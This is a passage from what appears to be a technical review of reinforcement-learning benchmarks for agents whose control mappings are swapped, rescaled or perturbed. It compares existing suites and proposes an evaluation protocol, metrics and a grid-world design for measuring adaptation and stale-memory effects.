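Here 𝒫 is a set of possible dynamics and J is the expected return. Suppose 𝒫 contains only the normal and the swapped corridor. A policy without memory can reach the goal in both only if it sometimes chooses at random. The coin-toss policy described earlier takes 80 steps on average, while an agent that learns from its first step needs at most 7. When actions are remapped, an agent should therefore identify the change rather than rely on a single policy that tolerates every possibility.

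If noise and swaps can both occur, the agent has to decide how many wrong moves to see before it reverses its commands. Suppose it assigns a swap a prior probability of 1 per cent, and commands go wrong 10 per cent of the time under either interface. Each time "right" moves it left, the odds of a swap grow by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The probability of a swap rises to 8 per cent after one such move, 45 per cent after two in a row and 88 per cent after three, so the agent should wait for the third before it reverses its commands. An agent that has encountered only noise in training has had no reason to reverse them, so training on noise could make it slower to recognise a swap.

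### How RobustRLlib changes actions

RobustRLlib is the broadest suite, in which Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under 273 perturbation settings. Their definition of an action shift includes swapped controls, but the settings they tested are much narrower.

Only eight of the main grid's 220 settings count as altered actions, all in two maze tasks where the agent pushes a ball in two dimensions. In these settings, the software opposes the agent's command, removes part of its push towards the goal, or rotates the command's direction. Rotation is the closest to a remapping, since an agent could undo it if the angle stays the same.

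Another 70 settings change the strength of the actuators, usually to between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal, but to as little as 0.05 times normal in one maze. Chen and colleagues count these as changed dynamics, but weakening a motor's response to every command also rescales the action interface. Nearly a third of the grid therefore tests one kind of action remapping. No setting reverses a single actuator or swaps two actuators.

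The researchers trained each agent under normal conditions, froze it and ran it for 20 episodes in each setting, with five training seeds. They converted each agent's return to a scale on which 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong one. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points more under the most severe, and both groups did much worse as the changes grew. These averages cover gravity, friction and body shape as well as actuators, so they don't show how well the agents handled altered actions.

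A second set of tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and separated the sources of change. Five settings altered the robot's actions:

- Two added random noise, either uniform between −0.10 and 0.10 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10.
- One added a constant 0.05 to the command for every actuator.
- Two pushed back against whatever command the agent had chosen, by 0.10 or 0.20.

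An agent could cancel the constant offset by subtracting 0.05 from its commands. It could also counter much of the opposition by pushing harder, but it can't cancel the random noise.

Among agents trained by interacting with the environment, ATLA-SA-PPO did best under altered actions, although it was designed for distorted observations. It trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, and its training penalizes large changes in output caused by small distortions. It also has a memory of 100 steps, meant to help it infer lasting disturbances. Its lead could come from steadier outputs, this memory, or longer training (about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard PPO agent). The result combines noise, offset and opposition, so it doesn't show whether the agent identified even the constant offset.

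None of the 17 robust algorithms lists action shift as its target. Eleven target changed dynamics, four target distorted observations, and two target changes in appearance or in how parts of the task relate. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier papers on altered actions, but the library doesn't include their methods. One included method, RARL, does train against disturbed commands on a single reaching task. Because no algorithm lists action shift as its target, a high average score in this library is weak evidence about remapped actions. Some of the algorithms may still handle them, since a method's stated target was a poor guide to where it performed best.

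Some settings change during an episode. On Hopper, actuator strength falls gradually from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps in one test and cycles between 0.8 and 1.2 in another. These within-lifetime shifts are mild because every command still pushes in its original direction. The library also tests action delays. With delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, even the two agents with the highest returns kept the robot upright in only about a quarter of episodes.

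Counting the parts of the environment that a suite changes can give a misleading picture of its coverage. Chen and colleagues compare their library, RobustRLlib, with other suites by how many of four parts each one varies: observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs. RobustRLlib and an earlier suite, Robust-Gymnasium, both vary all four, but adding random noise to actions is enough to count as varying them.

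Noise can also do far less damage than a changed convention. In Robust-Gymnasium results reanalysed by Wibowo and colleagues, a PPO agent controlling a simulated cheetah had a return of 5,751 without noise. Gaussian noise on its actions lowered the return to 3,790 (a 34 per cent loss) at a standard deviation of 0.10 and to 3,072 (47 per cent) at 0.15. In ActionShift, hidden control conventions reduced success from nearly 100 per cent to almost zero. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an agent that loses a third of its return to noise could still lose all of it when its actions are swapped.

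### A taxonomy with room for remapping, and a test without it

The taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues lists five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting state, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the rewards. It counts swapped controls as a change in the dynamics.

The researchers tested all five kinds of change in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) learned to reach a goal with the commands up, down, left, right and stay. One part of the environment changed without notice at episode 250, and training continued to episode 400. To change the dynamics, the researchers made ten stationary obstacles start moving one cell per step, but the command "up" still moved the agent up. To change the policy's implementation, they rounded the numbers from which the agent chooses its action. None of the tests changed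 what the agent's commands do.

DQN recovered well from the moving obstacles. Its average success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.616, compared with 0.687 without any change. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the difference means a fall of about 19 percentage points over the last 150. The moving obstacles hurt PPO more than any other change did. Neither result shows how the algorithms would cope with swapped controls, even though a swap also counts as changed dynamics. An agent can avoid a moving obstacle with commands it already understands, but after a swap it has to relearn what the commands do. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one change within a component does not ensure robustness to others.

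### NS-Gym: changes during an episode, with or without notice

NS-Gym gives researchers much finer control over when a change happens and what the agent knows about it. Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, built it on Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments. A researcher chooses a parameter, a schedule that determines when it changes, and a function that determines how. The schedule can be continuous, stepwise, random or periodic. The agent may then get one of four levels of information:

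1. No notice.
2. A flag that identifies the changed parameter.
3. The flag and the size of the change.
4. An up-to-date model of the environment, which it can use for planning.

Two of the parameters affect what actions do. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, one parameter sets the strength of each push, so changing it rescales the actions. The other does the same in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The published CartPole experiments changed only the pole's mass, so they did not test this rescaling.

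In the three grid worlds, researchers can change how often the agent slips. In one FrozenLake experiment, the agent at first moved in its chosen direction 70 per cent of the time and in each perpendicular direction 15 per cent of the time. After its first move, these probabilities changed to 40 and 30 per cent. The chosen direction was still the most likely, so the commands kept their meanings. Keplinger and colleagues did not test giving all the probability to one perpendicular direction, which would rotate the four commands by 90 degrees.

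The comparison covers six algorithms, most of which plan by simulating possible futures. The table gives average rewards when the environment kept changing over several steps. Agents that were notified of a change could use an up-to-date model.

| Environment and change | Algorithm | With notice | Without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole gets heavier | Tree search with an old policy (PA-MCTS, weight 0.25) | 1,392 | 109 |
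| CartPole, pole gets heavier | Ordinary tree search (MCTS) | 703 | 149 |
| FrozenLake, more slipping | Ordinary tree search (MCTS) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| FrozenLake, more slipping | Planning for the worst case (RATS) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Bridge, more slipping | AlphaZero (search with a learned network) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notice generally improves performance, but their results support this much better for CartPole than for the slippery grids. A likely reason is that the best move on a slippery lake is often the same whether the agent slips 30 or 60 per cent of the time, so a more accurate model changes few decisions. RATS does well on FrozenLake because it is cautious, which doesn't require knowing the exact slip probability. After a permutation, an agent with an accurate model could act correctly straight away, but a cautious agent without one would still use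 the wrong commands.

Having time to retrain after notice of a change did not always help. DDQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, had 0.4 seconds to update its network with the new model. In FrozenLake, when the probability of moving in the chosen direction rose once from 0.7 to 0.8, DDQN scored 0.53 with this update and 0.91 without notice.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether agents can discover a change for themselves. An agent with an up-to-date model doesn't have to, and of the six algorithms, only ADA-MCTS tries to learn the new dynamics from its own experience. Without being told of the change, it had the highest score on FrozenLake (0.67) when the probability of moving in the chosen direction fell to 0.4, but it trailed several others when the probability was 0.8. In tests with a single change, the change came after the agent's first decision. An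 agent with a memory would have only one outdated step stored, so these tests would barely reveal a problem with stale context, even though the change occurs within an episode.

### Coverage of action changes

The table compares these suites with four benchmarks from earlier sections. Only ScrambleToolBench reorders what actions do while the agent still remembers the old order, and it does this with software tools, between tasks. None of the suites swaps or reverses a robot's controls in the middle of an episode without telling the agent.

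| Suite | Random noise | Rescaling | Sign flip or new order | Actions added or removed | Delay | When the change happens and what the agent is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRLlib | Yes | Yes, as actuator strength | No, but rotates pushes in two mazes | No | Yes | Mostly between training and testing, with some actuator changes mid-episode; no notice |
| NS-Gym | Yes, as slipping | Available, but not in the published experiments | No | No | No | Mid-episode; from no notice to a full model |
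| Wibowo and colleagues' grid | No | No | No | No | No | During training, at episode 250; no notice |
| ActionShift | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Between training and testing; no notice |
| Pan and colleagues' benchmark | No | No | No | Yes | No | Between training stages; the agent is told which actions are available |
| ScrambleToolBench | Yes, as random failures | No | Yes, new order | No | No | Between tasks, with memory kept; no notice |
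| PIPE | No | No | No, only new names | No | No | Between training and testing; the agent sees the new names |

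## How to build changed action meanings into an evaluation suite

Run and Ding propose a protocol for testing frozen agents when any part of the environment changes. It needs only a few additions to test cases where commands are remapped while the agent still remembers their old effects.

Earlier work contains parts of the protocol. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) wraps a collection of small grid worlds in software that changes the rules at a chosen episode. Some of its 11 ready-made changes affect actions, for example by making "forward" move the agent two cells, but none reorders the commands, and the agents continue to train after the change. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) tested a frozen transformer on maps that changed without notice after 30 episodes. Its performance dropped, then returned almost to its earlier level. However, only the maps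 changed, so what the model had learned about its commands stayed correct.

### The protocol in six steps

Applied to remapped actions, Run and Ding's protocol works as follows:

1. Choose an environment and a shift. Here the commands trade effects, while the room, the goal and the rewards stay the same.
2. Run a lifetime. The agent first acts under the old mapping, m₀, then under a new one, m₁, and finally under m₀ again.
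3. Build paired contexts. Take one situation after the change and give the agent different memories of the past: none, valid recent experience, the same experience plus old trajectories, and its own record cut off at the moment of the change.
4. Freeze the policy. Only the way the agent manages its memory may vary, for example by keeping everything, keeping the last k steps or retrieving selected episodes.
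5. Measure performance before the change, just after it, during recovery and after the old mapping returns.
6. Find the cause of any failure by changing one part at a time.

Step 2 returns to m₀ so that an agent can't do well just by forgetting. An agent that remembers only its last few steps can recover quickly from the first change, but it has to rediscover the old controls when they come back. An agent that never discards anything still has its experience with the old controls, but that experience slows its recovery from the first change. Run and Ding therefore recommend that every test of memory include one case where old experience misleads and one where it is useful again.

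Step 4 matters because an agent that updates its parameters could recover through ordinary training, which wouldn't show that it can learn the new controls from its memory.

### Leaving successful old trajectories in memory

Run and Ding's test for action-token mismatch keeps old trajectories in the agent's memory after a remapping. These should be successful trajectories, because an agent can easily ignore poor ones. In the control, the agent faces the same remapped environment but also receives the new mapping, either directly or through updated action descriptions.

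The cost of the old trajectories is the stale-context sensitivity:

S_stale = J(valid context) − J(valid context + stale context)

J is the expected return in the remapped environment. The following invented scores show how the control helps to interpret it:

| What the agent has in memory | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps under the new controls | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same 20 steps and ten successful old episodes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
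| All of the above and the new mapping | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Both agents have a stale-context sensitivity of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Agent X recovers when it gets the mapping, so it can use the right commands but could not work them out from a mixed record. Agent Y fails even with the mapping. It may be copying its old successes, or it may be unable to use a mapping at all. A further test without the old episodes would distinguish these two explanations.

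We can also decode the agent's outputs with the old mapping. If the decoded actions would have taken the agent straight to the goal before the change, it had the right plan but chose the wrong commands for it. If the outputs make no sense under either mapping, the failure has another cause.

The contexts must differ only in the item under test. Ten extra episodes also make the record longer, so the second row needs neutral filler of the same length. Otherwise the record's length, rather than its content, might cause the drop. To measure the effect of length separately, Run and Ding suggest varying the amount of old experience while holding the new evidence fixed. If recovery takes longer as the old record grows, its length is part of the problem.

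A low stale-context sensitivity is not always good, because an agent that ignores its memory fails equally with and without the old episodes and so has a sensitivity of zero. X and Y do use their memory, since 20 steps of valid experience raise their scores from 0.1 to 0.9 (first two rows).

### A specification for a small grid world

Run and Ding recommend small, fully controlled environments for the first layer of testing, because the designer knows exactly what changed and can build an oracle. A complete specification could look like this:

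| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Room | 9 by 9 empty cells; the agent starts in the centre and sees its own position and the goal's |
| Goals | The 12 cells that are six steps away and need both a horizontal and a vertical move |
| Commands | Four numbered outputs, one for each direction |
| Score | 6 divided by the number of steps taken, or 0 if the agent has not arrived after 30 steps |
| Training orders | The normal order, four of the six swaps of two commands, and five of the eight rotations of three |
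| Held-out orders | The other two swaps and three rotations, plus all nine orders in which every command changes |
| Schedule | 300 episodes, with 100 consecutive episodes remapped; the change comes at a random point between episodes 81 and 121 |
| Memory | Never cleared by the test, and large enough to hold at least 600 steps |
| Signalling | Three versions: no notice, notice that the controls have changed, and the full new mapping |
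| Unchanged lifetimes | One in five, to catch agents that expect a change |
| Oracle | The trained policy, with every output translated through the current mapping |

Four commands have 24 possible orders. This design uses ten for training and holds out 14. The held-out swaps and rotations test whether the agent can handle new examples of a familiar kind of change. The other nine held-out orders are harder because they change the meaning of every command, whereas in training at least one command always kept its meaning.

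The memory limit depends on how many steps the task takes. A skilled agent needs six steps per episode, so 100 successful episodes fill 600 steps. With a 50-step memory, the record from before the change would disappear after a few episodes, and the test would barely measure the effect of stale context.

Each agent should run alongside several baselines:

- The same policy with no memory, which shows how much it can do without adapting.
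- The same policy with its full record, and with only its last 50 steps.
- The same policy with its memory cleared at the moment of the change. If this version does much better, the agent's main difficulty is knowing what to forget.
- An agent that picks commands at random.
- A hand-written learner that knows the commands have been reordered but not how.

The designer has to run the baseline without memory separately for every order, because some changes do little damage. For example, if "up" and "right" are swapped, an agent that ignores the change still reaches the three goals below and to the left of the start, a quarter of all goals. If "up" is swapped with "down" and "left" with "right", the same agent always moves away from the goal.

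### Measuring damage and recovery

Let J_e be the agent's score in episode e, J*_e the oracle's score, and τ the first episode after the change. For episodes that start afresh, Run and Ding's measures become:

Post-change return = Σ_(k=0…K−1) J_(τ+k)

Recovery time = min{ k ≥ 0 : Σ_(i=0…w−1) J_(τ+k+i) ≥ α Σ_(i=0…w−1) J*_(τ+k+i) }

Dynamic regret = Σ_e (J*_e − J_e)

K is the number of episodes counted after the change, w is the width of the window used to smooth out random variation, and α is the fraction of the oracle's score that an agent must reach to count as recovered.

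For example, suppose a lifetime has 300 episodes, the controls are remapped for the middle 100, and the oracle scores 1 throughout. Agent A scores 1 with the normal controls and 0 with the new ones. Agent B scores 0.7 with the normal controls, and with the new ones it fails the first ten episodes and then scores 0.6.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes 1–100, normal | 1 | 0.7 |
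| Episodes 101–200, remapped | 0 | 0 for ten episodes, then 0.6 |
| Episodes 201–300, normal | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average return | 0.667 | 0.647 |
| Dynamic regret | 100 | 106 |
| Post-change return, 100 episodes | 0 | 54 |
| Recovery time, α = 0.5 and w = 10 | Never | 9 episodes |

A has higher average return and lower dynamic regret than B, but only B recovers. A scores high in the last phase because its old controls came back, and an agent with no memory could score just as high.

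Dynamic regret doesn't correct the ranking because, on a shared schedule, it contains the same information as average return. The oracle's total is 300 for both agents, so their regrets are 300 − 200 = 100 and 300 − 194 = 106. Regret is more useful when we compare schedules of different difficulty or split it by phase. A's regret in the three phases is 0, 100 and 0, and B's is 30, 46 and 30.

The ranking also depends on how long the remapping lasts, which is an arbitrary choice by the designer. If it lasted 110 episodes and the outer phases stayed the same, the two agents would tie. If it lasted even longer, B would win.

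The window used to measure recovery time must not extend past the end of the remapped phase. In this example, a window that starts 95 episodes after the change contains five of A's failures under the remapped controls and five of its successes after the old controls return. Its average is 0.5, so the formula as written would give A a recovery time of 95 episodes.

The threshold also has to suit the agent. With α = 0.8, B never recovers, but it scored only 0.7 before the change. Reporting recovery relative to the agent's own earlier score avoids this problem, since B gets back to 0.6, or 86 per cent of its earlier score. On its own, that measure would favour agents that were poor to begin with.

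Some runs never recover, so their recovery times can't go into an average. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, use a score that avoids the problem. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, gives language-model agents streams of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications, which change without notice. The agents can keep notes from one task to the next. If an agent's notes on an affected topic are first fully correct after task k of a window of L tasks, it scores

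100(L − k + 1)/L

and it scores 0 if they never are. Applied to single episodes in the example, with any score of at least 0.5 counting as recovery, this gives B 90 points and A none.

The agent that responds fastest to a change may not be the one that recovers most fully. Of the 20 models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra ranked second on this recovery score but tenth on the share of required updates that its notes contained after the first affected task. A suite should therefore report results from the first few episodes after a change separately from later results.

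### Keeping the new mapping secret

The agent must be able to learn the mapping and the time of the change only by acting. If the controls change on a fixed schedule, such as always at episode 101, an agent with a long enough record can learn to expect the change. NS-Gym (Keplinger and colleagues) has a similar risk within episodes, because its observations include the number of steps since the episode began. Randomizing the time of the change and including lifetimes without one make episode and step counts much less useful for predicting it.

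File names, error messages and the order in which the software lists the commands can also reveal the mapping. A separate classifier, trained on everything the agent receives before its first action under the new controls, can test for this. If it guesses the mapping correctly more often than chance would, some of that information is leaking the mapping. Huang and colleagues inspect their task instructions and tool interfaces for leaked answers and unintended shortcuts.

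### Proving that the task remains solvable

An agent can fail because the remapped task is impossible. Huang and colleagues rule this out by replaying a reference solution for every task, in order and with the scheduled changes. They check that each solution earns the expected score within the action budget. They also check that some sequence of actions reveals the changed information and leaves enough of the budget to correct for it. The second check is essential when the remapping is silent, because the reference solution already uses the new commands and so doesn't show that an agent could discover them.

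Reaching any goal in the grid world requires moving in two of the four directions, so only two commands can move the agent away from it. A learner that never repeats a command after seeing it move the wrong way makes at most two such mistakes in an episode. Each mistake adds two steps, one for the move and one to make up for it. The learner therefore arrives within 6 + 4 = 10 steps, well below the limit of 30, and scores at least 0.6. The start is four cells from every wall, so no wall can block the first trial of a command.

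The agent also has to experience the change. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) planned to reverse the actuators of two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, partway through each episode. In preliminary tests, every episode ended before the first reversal, so the tests could not measure adaptation and the researchers declared them invalid.

### Checking that difficulty stays the same

If the new mapping also makes the task harder, a lower score doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to adapt. Balloch and colleagues sort changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A "barrier" makes it longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" leaves it the same. For example, making "forward" move two cells is a shortcut. A pure permutation of the actions is a delta, because the agent can undo it.

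Zhang and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six actuators. Their test reverses three actuators at a time, in one of four patterns, and changes the pattern without notice every 250 steps. With the same starting state and random noise, a policy that was given the current pattern and undid it got exactly the same return as it did with no actuators reversed. They also proved that this holds however often the pattern changes.

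The proof requires that the translated commands stay within the permitted range. Reversing or reordering commands satisfies this if all actuators have the same symmetric limits, but rescaling may not, because compensating for a weakened motor can require a command beyond its limit.

A designer can run the same check on any suite by comparing the oracle's scores before and after the change. The comparison also gives a scale for interpreting other results. On HalfCheetah, a policy that ignored the reversals had an average return of 340, and the same policy had 3,422 when given the current pattern. BAPR, which has to infer the pattern from the robot's movements, reached 3,297, recovering about 96 per cent of the return lost to the reversals, though it was given the four possible patterns in advance.

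An average over the whole episode hides the errors that occur just after a switch. BAPR identified the pattern correctly 98.6 per cent of the time overall, but it was wrong in 47 per cent of the first eight steps after a switch. HalfCheetah can keep running through these errors, but a robot that has to keep its balance might fall.

Designers should also fix their thresholds before they see results, since α, w and the length of each phase can change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues registered theirs in advance. One rule required BAPR to beat each rival in at least eight of ten training runs. BAPR beat SAC, a standard algorithm, in only seven, so they reported that the whole test had failed, although BAPR's average return was 44 per cent higher.

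They also counted the ten training runs as their sample, not the 30 combinations of runs and test schedules. The same caution applies to mappings, so the grid world tests all 14 held-out orders.

### Putting a price on probes

If an agent could probe without limit or penalty, it could test all its commands before every episode and would never need to remember them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, therefore counts every action that affects the game, including exploratory ones, but not internal reasoning. ReScopeBench limits the resources agents can use to look things up, which gives them a reason to keep notes. Its best model scored 81.1 out of 100 with notes and 25.9 without them.

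The grid world charges for probes through the number of steps, but the charge is small. Consider an agent that forgets everything after each episode and tries its commands in random order. Before it knows the two it needs, it makes no wrong moves in a sixth of episodes, one in a third and two in half. Its average score is

1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.72

It gets this score in all three phases. Its dynamic regret over 300 episodes is 85, lower than that of A or B, and its recovery time is zero because the change doesn't affect its score. This forgetful agent can cope with new controls, but forgetting lowers its score in every episode, even with the normal controls, where an agent that remembered its commands could score 1.

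To test memory, a designer should either require a high score before the change as well as a fast recovery after it, or penalize each wrong move more heavily.

The scoring should not reward luck either. In ARC-AGI-3, a program that acts at random for up to a million steps must not complete any level beyond the introductory one. Random moves will sometimes reach the goal in the grid world, so the designer needs to measure how often this happens, then either subtract that rate from the score or lower the step limit.

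### Are arbitrary remappings too unrealistic?

Few robots will have their four directions shuffled at random, so we can't use success in the grid world to predict how often an agent will fail in use. But with a permutation, the difficulty stays the same, the correct response is known, and the designer can attribute a failure to the changed commands. A realistic fault often changes several things at once, which makes a poor result hard to explain. A worn motor, for example, is weaker and slower and may also overheat.

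Some real changes resemble these artificial ones. Robot datasets differ in whether 1 opens or closes a gripper, and a software update can reorder motor channels. A suite could give more weight to the kinds of remapping that engineers encounter, provided it still reports results on the others separately.

After the controlled test, the same protocol can be applied to more realistic environments. In ReScopeBench, "tool-path changes" alter the tools, or the sequence of tools, that can complete an operation. Before such a change, agents that kept their notes had a large advantage over agents that started every task without them. This advantage fell by 36.6 points at the first affected task and was still 8.7 points below its earlier level three tasks later. When the location or identifier of a resource changed instead, the advantage initially fell by a similar amount, 36.0 points, but had almost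 fully recovered three tasks later. The two kinds of change occurred in different applications, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to test changed actions separately from other changes.

### Changes that an agent cannot identify safely

Sometimes no agent can discover the new mapping without risking harm. Suppose one of the four cells next to the start is a drop, and every way of matching the four commands to the four directions is equally likely. Whichever command the agent tries first, it has a 25 per cent chance of falling. The oracle never falls, so scoring the agent against it would penalise the agent for a risk it couldn't avoid.

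The fair comparison is with the best agent that has the same information, such as the hand-written learner. A suite can make a dangerous change manageable by announcing it, providing a safe area for probes, or letting the agent stop and ask for help. Without any of these, the agent's result depends on luck. The suite should always report accidents separately from return, because an agent could recover its score by probing recklessly.

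Other changes are impossible to identify because they have had no effect so far. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent learns nothing about an actuator it never uses. This does not affect the agent's performance until it needs that actuator, as with the reversed wrist rotation in the cube-pushing example.

A suite should therefore score what the agent achieves and treat its ability to identify the mapping as a diagnostic. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with a simulated reaching arm called Reacher, accumulating evidence over time raised identification accuracy from 51 to 81 per cent but did not measurably improve the return.

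### Would agents learn the test instead of the skill?

A developer could train an agent on all 24 orders of four commands, so that none would be new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened to its earlier puzzles. It argues that developers can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train a model on them until it needs little adaptation at test time. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned that code.

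Memorising the 24 orders is less useful than memorising puzzle solutions, because the agent still has to find out which order currently applies. But knowing the possible orders is a large advantage, as the robot arms in ActionShift showed. Training on permutations doesn't guarantee adaptation. When Sinii and colleagues reordered the actions in Algorithm Distillation's training data, its success on reordered actions did not improve.

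Developers should still be free to train on remappings, since an agent that learns to handle unseen ones has learned the skill being tested. Run and Ding ask researchers to report whether similar changes appeared in training. Researchers can then report separate grid-world scores for orders used in training, unseen orders of a familiar kind, and the nine orders in which every command changes. Keeping the held-out orders private would help little, because anyone can list all 24. A version with 50 commands has far too many orders to cover in training.

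A stronger check is to change the controls in only part of the room, so that no single permutation describes the whole room. For example, "up" and "down" could swap only in the right half. The oracle still needs six steps, so the task is no harder for an agent that knows the rule. An agent that has learned only to pick one of the 24 permutations will find the correct one on the left and then fail on the right. An agent that keeps checking whether its commands do what it expects can notice the difference and learn the second set of controls.
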